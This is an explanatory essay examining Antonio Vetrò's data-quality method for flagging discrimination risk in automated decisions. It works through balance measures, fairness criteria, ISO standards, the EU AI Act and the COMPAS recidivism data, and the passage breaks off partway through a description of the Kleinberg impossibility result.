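# Antonio Vetrò's data-quality approach to identifying discrimination risk in automated decisions

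## The proposal to treat imbalanced data as a risk factor

Antonio Vetrò is a computer engineer who studies data quality and the social effects of automated decisions. In 2021 he was an assistant professor at the Politecnico di Torino, in Italy, and a senior research fellow at its Nexa Center for Internet & Society.

Vetrò's proposal concerns software that learns from records of past decisions. A bank can train a program on its old loans to recommend who gets a new one, and an employer can do the same with old job applications. If the records come from years in which a group did badly, or if they hardly include the group, the program may continue to disadvantage it. He wants whoever builds, buys or audits such a program to measure how evenly the training data represent different groups, and to treat a low score as a warning that the program may discriminate.

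An automated decision-making (ADM) system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people, together with its data and the setting in which an organisation uses it. A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex, ethnic origin or age, on which Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination. A class is a value that an attribute can take, such as "female" for sex. Imbalance is an unequal distribution of records among the classes. A balance measure expresses it as a number from 0 (all records in one class) to 1 (equal classes), and Vetrò's program uses four of them: the Gini, Shannon and Simpson indexes and the Imbalance Ratio. Accurate data can be imbalanced, as in a record of employees in the technology sector, most of whom are men.

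### Three criteria of fairness

Whether a system treats groups unfairly depends on what one compares. The usual criteria come from a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. To see how they differ, suppose a bank tests a classifier on 200 old loans whose outcomes it knows, 100 from each of two groups. The target variable is the outcome the classifier tries to predict, here repayment or default. A positive prediction is "will repay".

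| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in the trial | 100 | 100 |
| Borrower repaid | 50 | 20 |
| Classifier predicted repayment | 50 | 32 |
| Predicted repayment, borrower repaid | 40 | 16 |
| Predicted repayment, borrower defaulted | 10 | 16 |

Independence requires that all groups receive the positive prediction at the same rate. It fails here because the rates are 50% for group A and 32% for group B. Separation requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. It holds because the classifier correctly predicted repayment for 80% of the good borrowers in each group (40 of 50, and 16 of 20) and wrongly predicted it for 20% of the bad ones (10 of 50, and 16 of 80). Sufficiency requires that a given prediction is equally likely to be right for every group. It fails because "will repay" was right 80% of the time for group A and 50% for group B.

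An unfairness measure is the size of such a gap. In this example, it is 0.18 for independence and 0 for both parts of separation. With more than two groups, the measure is the average gap over all pairs. *A Data Quality Approach to the Identification of Discrimination Risk* (Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati, 2021) uses independence and separation in its tests and leaves sufficiency to later work.

As the table illustrates, a classifier that makes mistakes cannot in general satisfy both separation and sufficiency if two groups repay at different rates. Both groups in the example supply 100 loans, so training data with the same make-up would score a perfect 1 on every balance measure in Vetrò's method, yet two of the three criteria would still fail. A high balance score therefore cannot rule out discrimination, and a low one is at most a reason to suspect it.

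### From data quality to discrimination

Vetrò (2021) made the full argument in a law journal article, *Imbalanced data as risk factor of discriminating automated decisions*, which opens with an example about machine parts. A program predicts which components are about to break, having learned from the records of three suppliers. One sells several million pieces a year, another a few thousand, and the last fewer than a thousand. The program would probably be most accurate on the largest supplier's parts, because it has learned from far more of them. If the suppliers were groups of people, this difference in accuracy would become a difference in treatment.

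The cases involving people that Vetrò collects are more varied. From 2014 to 2017, Amazon worked on a tool for rating CVs, which it trained on ten years of CVs that came mostly from men. Amazon abandoned the tool because it systematically downgraded women. The research group AlgorithmWatch found that Facebook had shown an advertisement for truck drivers 4,864 times to men and 386 times to women. A commercial system for selecting patients for an intensive care program favoured white patients over black patients who were equally ill.

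Not all of these cases have the cause that the suppliers' example illustrates. Amazon's tool ranked women lower, which is a different fault from being less accurate about them. In the hospital case, by Vetrò's own account, the problem was that the score tracked the expected cost of treatment more than health. Adding more records of black patients with the same low costs would not have corrected this. His cases therefore do not support his statement that the systems he describes discriminate "because of imbalances in the input data". His proposal needs only the weaker claim that imbalance makes discrimination more likely, which can be tested.

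Vetrò turns the claim into a procedure by borrowing from international standards. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its sister body IEC publish a series on software quality called SQuaRE. The series breaks quality down into parts that engineers can measure. For instance, maturity is one part of reliability, and it can be measured by the average time between failures. ISO/IEC 25012, from 2008, applies this method to data and lists 15 characteristics of data quality. ISO/IEC 25024, from 2015, supplies the measures. One characteristic is completeness, which can be measured as the share of fields in a record that hold a value.

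The list of data quality characteristics does not include balance. A file of job applicants with every field filled in could therefore receive the highest score for the completeness of its records even if it contained no women.

What Vetrò takes from SQuaRE is mainly the chain of effects that connects its parts. Better data improve the system, and a better system improves "quality in use", that is, how well the system serves people in its real setting. (Programmers know the cruder version as "garbage in, garbage out".) Vetrò extends the chain to imbalance, in these steps:

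1. Imbalanced data can lead to imbalanced outputs.
2. In an ADM system, an imbalanced output means that people get different products, services or information according to their personal traits.
3. In fields such as wages, insurance or education, such a difference can amount to unjustified unequal treatment or discrimination.
4. Discrimination lowers the quality in use of the system, so imbalance belongs among the properties of data that an organisation should measure.

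Vetrò also classes imbalance as an "inherent" characteristic, meaning it depends only on the data, not on the hardware or software around them. Anyone who holds the dataset can therefore compute the score without access to the system.

The weak point is the analogy between imbalance and the other defects. A wrong date of birth is an error however the file is used, but an unequal number of men and women may be correct, and whether it does harm depends on the task and the classifier. Vetrò addresses this by making the score one input to a wider assessment, which draws on ISO 31000 (2018 edition), the general standard on risk management.

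ISO 31000 divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. In Vetrò's version, an organisation first identifies the risk that its system might discriminate in decisions that significantly affect people's lives. It then uses the balance measures to analyse how serious the risk is. To evaluate the risk, someone interprets the scores in light of the algorithm, the social context and the relevant law, and decides whether to act. The last step is to treat the risk.

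### What the score is for

Most researchers in algorithmic fairness study outputs. They choose a definition of fairness, measure how far a classifier departs from it and try to correct the classifier. Vetrò objects that no definition is generally accepted, because each carries a political or cultural view of what is fair, and that the mathematical definitions cannot all hold at once. He proposes examining the input data instead. A developer can count records before there is a model to test, when changing course is still easy, and an auditor can make the same count once the system is in use.

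The conflict between definitions remains, though. To test whether low balance predicts discrimination, Vetrò and colleagues had to decide what counted as discrimination, which meant choosing among the same criteria.

Vetrò and his colleagues were also not the first to measure data before training. They point to SageMaker Clarify, an Amazon tool that already offered eight measures of bias in training data. Only one measured the balance between groups, and it worked only for two classes, whereas the four measures they propose work for any number. The other seven measured how outcomes were distributed, which a balance measure leaves out. In the loan example, a balance measure would miss the difference between 50 borrowers who repaid and 20.

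Vetrò looks at imbalance "as risk factor and not as a technical fix". Engineers have long had techniques for removing it, such as duplicating records of the rare class or discarding some from the common one, but he leaves such corrections out of his method. He wants responsibility to stay with people instead of passing to "yet another algorithm". This is a sensible choice because someone who sees a low score for ethnicity could collect more data, test the classifier separately on the smallest group, or conclude that the system should not make this decision at all, and resampling the file doesn't settle which of these is right.

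Vetrò does not say which score should lead to which action. His diagram of the method marks both the criteria for action and the actions as future work. It is also unclear which measure to rely on when they disagree. In his one worked example, the COMPAS records of criminal defendants in Florida, the measures disagree on ethnicity, which scores 0.31 on the Simpson index and 0.73 on Gini. He expected to have first guidelines "in the following months". In the companion article, Vetrò and colleagues also leave out risk evaluation, and add that any thresholds would have to take account of ethics, legal requirements and the severity of the impact on individuals.

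The lack of a rule for separating high values from low ones matters because a risk indicator prompts human judgement only if the person reading it can tell which is which. A compliance officer who obtains both 0.31 and 0.73 for the same attribute cannot tell whether to worry.

### How the program developed

The idea began as a dataset label, proposed by Beretta, Vetrò and colleagues (2019) in *Ethical and Socially-Aware Data Labels*, a paper for a conference held in Lima in September 2018. Beretta and Vetrò wrote it with Bruno Lepri of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler and Juan Carlos De Martin of the Nexa Center. Each dataset would carry a short set of warnings for the engineers who would use it. The label had three components: disproportion between groups, correlations involving protected attributes, and ordinary data quality as described in ISO/IEC 25012.

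Beretta and colleagues tried it on the records of credit card clients in Taiwan from April to September 2005. Clients aged 25 to 40 heavily outnumbered the rest, so they advised caution in using age. Education was strongly correlated with default. The dataset still got the best possible result on the five measures of accuracy and completeness that they took from ISO/IEC 25024, so these standard measures revealed neither problem. The 2021 articles address the first problem, disproportion, but do not include the analysis of correlations in the balance score, even though counting records does not reveal a correlation between a protected attribute and the target variable.

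The next paper, *Identifying Risks in Datasets for Automated Decision-Making* (Mecati, Cannavò and colleagues, 2020), was presented at EGOV, a conference on electronic government. Vetrò, who co-wrote it with Marco Torchiano of the same university and others, later described it as an exploratory analysis of imbalance metrics on two datasets. In 2021 he published the law-journal article alone and the longer article in *Government Information Quarterly* with Torchiano and Mariachiara Mecati. The joint article applies the argument to public services, adds the Imbalance Ratio to the three indexes in the solo article, and tests all four on six datasets. Mecati, who was then writing her doctoral thesis on the subject, led the later papers, which include experiments where the group resampled real datasets to change their balance.

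In a separate line of work based on the same standards, Simonetta, Vetrò and colleagues (2021) looked for correlations between deficiencies in data quality and the decisions of algorithms, in *Integrating SQuARE data quality model with ISO 31000 risk management*. Alessandro Simonetta then continued without Vetrò. In *The SQuaRE Series as a Guarantee of Ethics*, Simonetta, Paoletti and Nakajima describe replacing the balance measures with a form of completeness, which has the advantage of already being listed in ISO/IEC 25012. They also replaced the average gap between groups with the largest gap, because an average can hide a severe disparity.

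Vetrò has since returned to his original subject, the documentation of datasets. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Experience*, use "extended data briefs", a format for describing a dataset to its users, to connect data measurement with ethical questions.

### The AI Act and the newer standard

When Vetrò wrote, the European Commission had only just proposed its AI Act, and he left the proposal out of his survey of EU policy because negotiations could still change it. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules on training data, in Article 10, apply to "high-risk" systems. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, harm fundamental rights or endanger health and safety. They must also take appropriate measures to detect,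 prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.

Article 10 sets no figures for these requirements, and *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for lacking specific metrics or methods for fairness. A developer could offer balance scores as part of the required examination, but the Act does not require them. Representative data can also be imbalanced. If 5% of a population belongs to a minority, a representative sample has 5 minority records in every 100, and its Imbalance Ratio, the size of the smaller class divided by the size of the larger, is about 0.05.

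Developers do not have to comply with Article 10 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the date, and according to the law firm Cooley it entered into force on 27 July 2026. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the original date recorded in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. However, if such systems are intended for public authorities, their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

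Another change in the Omnibus affects Vetrò's method more directly. Nobody can compute the balance of ethnic groups in a file that does not record ethnicity, and EU law restricts the processing of such sensitive data. The Act already contained an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process the data when they needed it to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may process the data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

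Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), numbered 5259-2, builds on ISO/IEC 25012 and 25024 and includes a clause on balance under "Additional data quality characteristics". Diversity and representativeness have their own clauses, so the standard distinguishes balance from representativeness, as the 5% example does. It appeared three years after Vetrò pointed out the omission of balance, but this timing is not evidence that his work influenced the standard or the AI Act. A European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), followed. Its adoption as a European standard does not by itself mean that developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act.

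Applying such measures is still a research problem. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) aims to make the measures in ISO/IEC 25024 and 5259 computable on real datasets. It separates measures that software can compute automatically from those that first require someone to supply parameters or domain knowledge.

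## The four balance measures and their test on constructed distributions

The two scores for ethnicity in the COMPAS records, 0.31 on Simpson and 0.73 on Gini, come from the same six shares. To see how, let m be the number of classes, f the share of records in a class, and Q the sum of the squared shares. Q is the chance that two records drawn at random (with the first put back before the second draw) belong to the same class. It equals 1 when one class holds everything and 1/m when all classes are equal. In this notation, the measures that Vetrò and colleagues use are:

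| Measure | Formula | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | m/(m − 1) × (1 − Q) | The chance that two random records differ in class, as a fraction of the highest possible chance |
| Shannon | −(sum of f × ln f) / ln m | How unpredictable the class of a random record is, as a fraction of the maximum |
| Simpson | (1/Q − 1) / (m − 1) | How many equal classes would give the same Q, rescaled |
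| Imbalance Ratio | smallest f / largest f | The two extreme classes only |

The first three are measures of diversity that ecologists and social scientists already used. The Imbalance Ratio normally divides the largest class by the smallest, but Vetrò and colleagues divide the smallest by the largest so that it too runs from 0 to 1. Shannon gives small classes more weight than Gini and Simpson do, because Gini and Simpson square each class's share, which reduces a share of 1% to 0.01%.

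The COMPAS file is 81% men and 19% women, so Q is 0.81² + 0.19² = 0.6922. The rest follows:

- Gini: 2 × (1 − 0.6922) = 0.62
- Shannon: (0.81 × 0.211 + 0.19 × 1.661) / 0.693 = 0.70
- Simpson: 1/0.6922 − 1 = 0.44
- Imbalance Ratio: 0.19 / 0.81 = 0.23

Vetrò and colleagues report 0.05 for the last of these. That looks like an error, because a dataset would need fewer than 5% women to score so low.

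### Empty classes and missing values

Vetrò and colleagues count a class even when no record falls in it, because they consider a dataset of only men, or only white people, imbalanced. The logarithm of zero is undefined, but f × ln f approaches 0 as f approaches 0, so an empty class adds 0 to the sum in the Shannon index. They treat missing values as a separate class, "NA".

Both rules have side effects. A file with equal numbers of men and women scores 1 on all four measures. If the form had offered a third answer that nobody chose, the same records would score 0.75 on Gini, 0.63 on Shannon, 0.50 on Simpson and 0 on the Imbalance Ratio. If instead 10 people in 1,000 leave the question blank and the rest are split equally between men and women, the Imbalance Ratio falls from 1 to 0.02.

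The boundaries between classes also affect the score. The three age bands in COMPAS (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) score 0.87 on Gini, but if an analyst merged the two older bands, the score would drop to about 0.68. Analysts can compare scores only if they use the same list of classes.

### The test

In the first study of their 2021 article, Vetrò and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgement of what counts as balanced. They constructed six kinds of distribution:

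- Max balance: all classes are equal.
- Max imbalance: one class holds everything.
- Quasi balance: half the classes are 10% above an equal share and half are 10% below.
- One off: one class is empty and the others are equal.
- Half high: half the classes are nine times as large as the other half.
- Power 2: each class is twice as large as the one before.

They made each kind with 2, 3, 5 and 8 classes, giving 24 distributions, 23 of them distinct. (With an odd number of classes, "half high" and "quasi balance" have one class in the middle.) Each of the three authors proposed a label for every distribution (balanced, uncertain or imbalanced), and they settled differences by discussion. For all four measures, they then read a score below 0.33 as "imbalanced", above 0.67 as "balanced", and anything between as "uncertain".

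All four measures matched the labels on the first three kinds. These are the other twelve distributions, with the authors' labels and the scores they published:

| Kind | Classes | Label | Gini | Shannon | Simpson | Imbalance Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One off | 2 | Imbalanced | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One off | 3 | Imbalanced | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| One off | 5 | Uncertain | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
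| One off | 8 | Balanced | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Half high | 2 | Imbalanced | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Half high | 3 | Imbalanced | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Half high | 5 | Imbalanced | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Half high | 8 | Imbalanced | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Power 2 | 2 | Uncertain | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Power 2 | 3 | Uncertain | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
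| Power 2 | 5 | Imbalanced | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Power 2 | 8 | Imbalanced | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The Imbalance Ratio had an accuracy of 88%, Simpson 67%, and Gini and Shannon 58% each. The twelve easy distributions supply 50 points of every figure. On the twelve in the table, the Imbalance Ratio was right nine times, Simpson four times, and Gini and Shannon twice each. (The article's text credits the Imbalance Ratio with eight, but 88% is 21 out of 24, which requires nine. The text seems to overlook the 0.50 for "power 2" with two classes.)

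Gini and Shannon did badly because they stay high on data that most people would call skewed. With two classes, a 9:1 split scores 0.36 on Gini. With eight classes, "half high" means that four classes hold 22.5% of the records each and four hold 2.5% each. Two random records then come from different classes 79.5% of the time. Gini divides this by the highest possible figure, 87.5%, which gives 0.91. Even if the four small classes were empty, Gini would still be 0.86.

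The Imbalance Ratio has the opposite fault. Its numerator is the size of the smallest class, so a single empty class makes it 0, however the other classes are distributed. Seven equal classes and an empty eighth get the same score as a file in which one class holds every record. The authors labelled the seven-of-eight case "balanced", so the 0 counted as an error. That label fits poorly with their own view that a dataset without any record of some group is imbalanced. If the eight classes were ethnic groups, a warning about discrimination would most need to mention the missing one, and for that purpose 0 is a better score than Gini's 0.98.

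### What the accuracy figures depend on

Vetrò and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on their judgements and on the distributions they chose. They suggest testing more distributions and using more judges, perhaps through crowd-voting. The mix of labels also affects the results, because eight of the twelve hard cases are labelled "imbalanced". A measure that always returned 0 would have been right on those eight, only one fewer than the Imbalance Ratio.

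The cut-offs matter even more. The Imbalance Ratio was too low in all three of its errors, and the other measures were too high in all of theirs, as one would expect when the same pair of cut-offs is applied to four different scales. With other cut-offs applied to the published scores, Simpson reproduces all 24 labels (at 0.60 and 0.83), and so does Shannon (at 0.84 and 0.93). No pair gets Gini or the Imbalance Ratio past 22, so the Imbalance Ratio, which won the published test, would tie for last. These cut-offs were chosen after looking at the labels, so they do not show how a measure would do on new distributions. But the published ranking is not evidence that the Imbalance Ratio detects imbalance better than the other measures.

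The authors suspected the cut-offs were a problem and recommend trying Gini and Shannon with "lower thresholds" to avoid missing cases of imbalance. But for measures that tend to give high scores, the cut-off below which a score counts as imbalanced would have to be higher.

### One quantity on several scales

For an attribute with two classes, all four measures depend only on p, the share of the smaller class. Gini is 4p(1 − p), Simpson is Gini/(2 − Gini), the Imbalance Ratio is p/(1 − p), and Shannon is the entropy of a coin flip that lands heads with probability p. Each increases with p, from 0 when the smaller class is empty to 1 when the classes are equal. All four therefore rank any set of two-class datasets in the same order, so any rank correlation with unfairness across those datasets is identical for all four.

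The measures differ in scale. A score of 0.33 corresponds to a minority of about 6% on Shannon, 9% on Gini, 15% on Simpson and 25% on the Imbalance Ratio. Using 0.33 as the threshold for all four therefore applies four different standards of imbalance, and the Imbalance Ratio's is by far the strictest. In *Detecting Risk of Biased Output with Balance Measures* (2022), Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano later gave each measure its own risk threshold and left Gini out of one figure because it was "very similar to Shannon".

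With more than two classes, Gini and Simpson still carry the same information, since both depend only on Q once m is fixed. One can convert between them without going back to the data:

Simpson = Gini / (m − (m − 1) × Gini)

For ethnicity in COMPAS, where m is 6, this gives a Simpson index of 0.73 / (6 − 5 × 0.73) = 0.31. The Gini and Simpson values therefore express the same measurement on different scales. The Simpson index is perhaps easier to interpret because it is based on 1/Q. Here Q is about 0.39, so 1/Q is about 2.6, which means the six recorded groups are as concentrated as 2.6 groups of equal size.

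Gini and Simpson can rank attributes differently only when the attributes have different numbers of classes. In COMPAS, sex is less balanced than ethnicity according to Gini (0.61 against 0.73), but more balanced according to Simpson. Vetrò interprets the Gini ranking as reflecting how strong a predictor sex is. However, Gini is calculated only from the shares of men and women, so it can't measure predictive strength. The rankings differ because the two formulas adjust differently for the number of classes.

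With three or more classes, Shannon is not a function of Q and can rank datasets differently from Gini and Simpson. In the test, however, Gini, Shannon and Simpson ranked the constructed distributions in the same order at each number of classes, and only the Imbalance Ratio ranked them differently. The test therefore showed differences in scale among those three measures, but not in what they detect.

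### What shares leave out

All four formulas treat classes as interchangeable. A file with 81% women and 19% men gets the same scores as COMPAS, and a reader can't tell from those scores which group is smaller or whether employers or courts have treated it badly in the past.

The formulas also don't include the makeup of the population or the number of records. A poor sample can therefore produce the same score as an accurate record of an unequal population. Ten people from a group in a file of 1,000 produce the same score as 10,000 in a file of a million, although a classifier can learn much more from 10,000.

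The largest omission, as in the loan example, is the outcome. Consider two training sets:

- An employer has records of 500 men and 500 women who applied for a job. The managers who made the decisions turned down many qualified women. All four measures give 1.
- A hospital has a faithful sample of a population in which 1% belong to a minority, and it has recorded every diagnosis correctly. Gini is 0.04, Shannon 0.08, Simpson 0.02 and the Imbalance Ratio 0.01.

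A classifier that learns the first set well will learn to reject qualified women. The second set may cause trouble if it has too few minority records or if the illness takes a different form in the minority, and someone should test for that. But the measures score the first set as perfectly safe and the second as close to the worst possible. No choice of cut-off can correct this, because it follows from the measures' definitions.

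### Combinations of attributes

A balance score covers one attribute at a time. If a file holds 500 white women and 500 black men, both sex and ethnicity score 1, even though the file contains no black women or white men.

In *Metrics for Identifying Bias in Datasets* (Simonetta, Trenta et al., 2021), Vetrò and three co-authors proposed a measure that can catch this. Its first form, minimum completeness, is the share of possible combinations that occur at least once, which is 0.5 in the example. Its second, maximum completeness, also takes account of how often they occur. It is N/(K × M), where N is the number of records, K the number of possible combinations and M the number of records in the most common one. This divides the average size of a combination by the largest, whereas the Imbalance Ratio divides the smallest by the largest. A single empty combination therefore does not reduce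 maximum completeness to 0.

In *The use of Maximum Completeness to Estimate Bias in AI-based Recommendation Systems*, Simonetta, Paoletti and Venticinque applied the second form to race and sex in COMPAS. Six ethnic groups and two sexes make 12 combinations, and the largest is African-American men, with 2,626 records. Full completeness would require 12 × 2,626 = 31,512 records. The file has 6,172, so the score is just under 0.20.

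Minimum completeness can also miss absent groups. Simonetta and colleagues tested it on an artificial dataset with five columns of five values each, which makes 3,125 combinations. When they deleted all 625 rows that had a certain value in the first column, the score stayed at 1 because their code counted only the values it found in the file. Counting the missing value as possible would have given a score of 0.80. They left open which score is right.

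Maximum completeness also has a floor of 1/K, so a file containing only men scores 0.5 for sex even when women count as a possible class. Simonetta and colleagues nevertheless set the upper limit of their least complete group at 0.33, so no two-class attribute can fall into it. Like the balance measures, both forms of completeness ignore the recorded outcome, so the employer's file of 500 men and 500 women would again score 1.

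## Comparisons across existing datasets

The constructed distributions could show only whether a measure detects imbalance, since no classifier had learned from them. In the second study of their 2021 article, Vetrò and colleagues used real records to ask whether the attributes with low balance are also the ones on which a classifier treats groups differently. They chose six popular datasets:

| Source | Outcome to predict | Protected attributes | Predictions |
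|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Florida | Reoffending within two years | 3 | Existing risk scores |
| Juvenile justice, Catalonia | Reoffending by the end of 2013 | 6 | Existing risk scores |
| Credit card clients, Taiwan | Default in the next month | 2 | Authors' classifier |
| Statlog, loans from a German bank | Good or bad credit risk | 3 | Authors' classifier |
| Income, US census of 1994 | Earning over $50,000 a year | 4 | Authors' classifier |
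| Students at two Portuguese schools | Passing mathematics or Portuguese | 6 for each subject | Authors' classifier |

Each attribute has one row of results, with four balance scores and three unfairness measures (for independence, true positive rates and false positive rates). The student attributes have a separate row for each subject, which brings the total to 30 rows.

COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Vetrò and colleagues treated a score above 4 out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending. They set the cut-off for the Catalan scores so that about 45% of the young people counted as risky, roughly the share in COMPAS. For the other four sources, they trained a logistic regression, a standard classifier that adds up weighted attributes, on a random 70% of the records and tested it on the rest. They computed balance on the training records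 and unfairness on the test records.

### The correlations

If low balance goes with unfairness, balance scores and unfairness should be negatively correlated. Vetrò and colleagues used the Spearman coefficient, which compares only how the two measures rank the rows. It is −1 when the two rankings are exactly opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| | Gini | Shannon | Simpson | Imbalance Ratio |
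|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | −0.28 | −0.35 | −0.44 | −0.51 |
| True positive rates | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| False positive rates | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.29 |

The Imbalance Ratio performed best on all three. Every measure did best on true positive rates and worst on false positive rates, where Gini was useless.

Individual attributes vary a good deal around these averages. Here is one that fits the hypothesis and two that do not:

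| Attribute | Gini | Imbalance Ratio | Independence gap | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign worker, German credit | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Sex, census income | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Age category, COMPAS | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Vetrò and colleagues acknowledge both exceptions and several others. An auditor relying on the Gini index would have judged age in COMPAS to be well balanced, although the gaps between age groups are among the larger ones in the study.

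The table gives the Imbalance Ratio for sex in COMPAS as 0.05 instead of 0.23, evidently because it was swapped with the independence gap in the same row, which is printed as 0.23. The gap must be below about 0.15, because men and women had almost the same true and false positive rates and their reoffending rates differed by only 13 percentage points. Swapping the two numbers back reproduces the published correlation of −0.51, whereas the printed table gives −0.48, so the analysis seems to have used the right values.

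### What thirty rows can show

With 30 independent rows, a Spearman coefficient is significant at the 5% level if its absolute value exceeds about 0.36. All four measures would meet this threshold for true positive rates, only Simpson and the Imbalance Ratio would for independence, and none would for false positive rates.

But the rows are not independent. Twelve cover the same six attributes of Portuguese students, once for each of two school subjects, and all 30 come from only seven sets of predictions. A standard test would therefore understate the uncertainty.

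A more serious problem is the number of classes. Three of the Catalan rows describe where the same young people came from:

| Attribute | Classes | Imbalance Ratio | Independence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign or not ("stranger") | 2 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Area of origin | 5 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Country of origin | 35 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The people and their risk scores are identical in all three rows. Dividing the people into more groups lowers the Imbalance Ratio, because the smallest of the 35 country groups has very few people. It can also widen the average gap, partly because rates in tiny groups vary by chance. The two could therefore be negatively correlated even if balance had no effect on how the system treats anyone.

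One can check how much this matters by splitting the published rows according to the number of classes and recomputing the correlations for the Imbalance Ratio (with the two COMPAS numbers exchanged):

| | All 30 rows | 9 rows with two classes | 21 rows with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | −0.51 | −0.39 | −0.10 |
| True positive rates | −0.67 | −0.69 | −0.46 |
| False positive rates | −0.29 | −0.49 | +0.38 |

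Among attributes with more than two classes, the relation with independence nearly disappears and the relation with false positive rates reverses. Only the relation with true positive rates appears in both groups. Nine rows are too few to say much about two-class attributes, and seven of the nine are sex, so the full correlation is partly a comparison of sex with the other attributes.

Vetrò and colleagues also divided the rows at a balance score of 0.33 and compared unfairness on either side. They call Shannon's performance on true positive rates "excellent". However, only two rows score below 0.33 on Shannon (foreign worker in the German data and native country in the census data), and these have the two largest true positive gaps in the study. The Imbalance Ratio puts 23 of the 30 rows below 0.33, which would give a compliance officer many warnings to follow up.

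Vetrò and his colleagues advise using the measures in combination. They favour the Imbalance Ratio except where some classes are empty or nearly so, and suggest pairing it with Simpson, which a single empty class does not reduce to 0. But the Imbalance Ratio was 0.02 or less in 14 of the 30 rows, so its lead over the other measures depends heavily on the kind of data for which they advise against it.

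### COMPAS and the size of the groups

A correlation would be enough for a rough warning sign, but Vetrò also makes a causal claim about COMPAS. He writes that COMPAS treated black and white defendants differently mainly because the data contained more black defendants (51%) than white ones (34%).

The disparity itself is well documented. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica compared the scores with what happened over the next two years, counting a new arrest as reoffending. These are the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

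| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Did not reoffend, but COMPAS predicted it | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Reoffended, and COMPAS predicted it | 1,369 (72%) | 505 (52%) |

(The ethnicity row in the 30-row comparison is a poor guide to this disparity. It averages 15 pairs of groups, of which black and white defendants are one. Nine of the pairs involve Asian or Native American defendants, who together make up 0.7% of the file.)

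The first difficulty with Vetrò's explanation is that COMPAS did not learn from these records. ProPublica obtained scores that the Broward County sheriff's office had already issued for 18,610 people in 2013 and 2014, then searched court and jail records up to April 2016 for later offenses. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), a document from the company behind the tool, predates those scores. Northpointe developed the general recidivism scale on people awaiting sentence or starting probation, and turned raw scores into ranks from 1 to 10 by comparing each person with a reference group.

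Journalists assembled the COMPAS file after the scores were produced, so its make-up can't have caused them. Vetrò would need the ethnic make-up of Northpointe's development sample, which he does not give. The mistake is understandable because, according to Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, researchers in algorithmic fairness adopted the file as a benchmark, a practice that critics say ignores its context.

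For COMPAS and the Catalan data, Vetrò and colleagues measured balance in the file that held the scores, without knowing what model had produced them. Nine of the 30 rows used in the correlations therefore do not test whether imbalance in known training data leads to unfairness.

### Base rates

The other difficulty would remain even if COMPAS had learned from the Broward file. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how a group's false positive rate (FPR) depends on its base rate p, the share of the group who reoffend:

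FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here PPV is the share of positive predictions that are right, and TPR is the true positive rate. The formula comes from counting flags in a group of N people, of whom pN reoffend. The tool correctly flags TPR × pN people, and for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the formula, and N cancels.

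Vetrò's figures imply base rates of 52% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and true positive rate are both 60% in each group, the false positive rates are 43% and 26%, not far from the 45% and 23% that ProPublica found. Copying white defendants' records until the groups were equal in size would not change either group's false positive rate.

Vetrò comes close to this point when he adds that black reoffenders made up 27% of the dataset and white reoffenders 13%. The ratio is two to one because there were 1.5 times as many black defendants as white defendants and their recorded reoffending rate was 1.3 times as high, but the formula uses only the reoffending rates.

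Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result. They set three conditions:

- Within each group, a score means what it claims: of the people who get a score of 30%, 30% reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in every group.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in every group.

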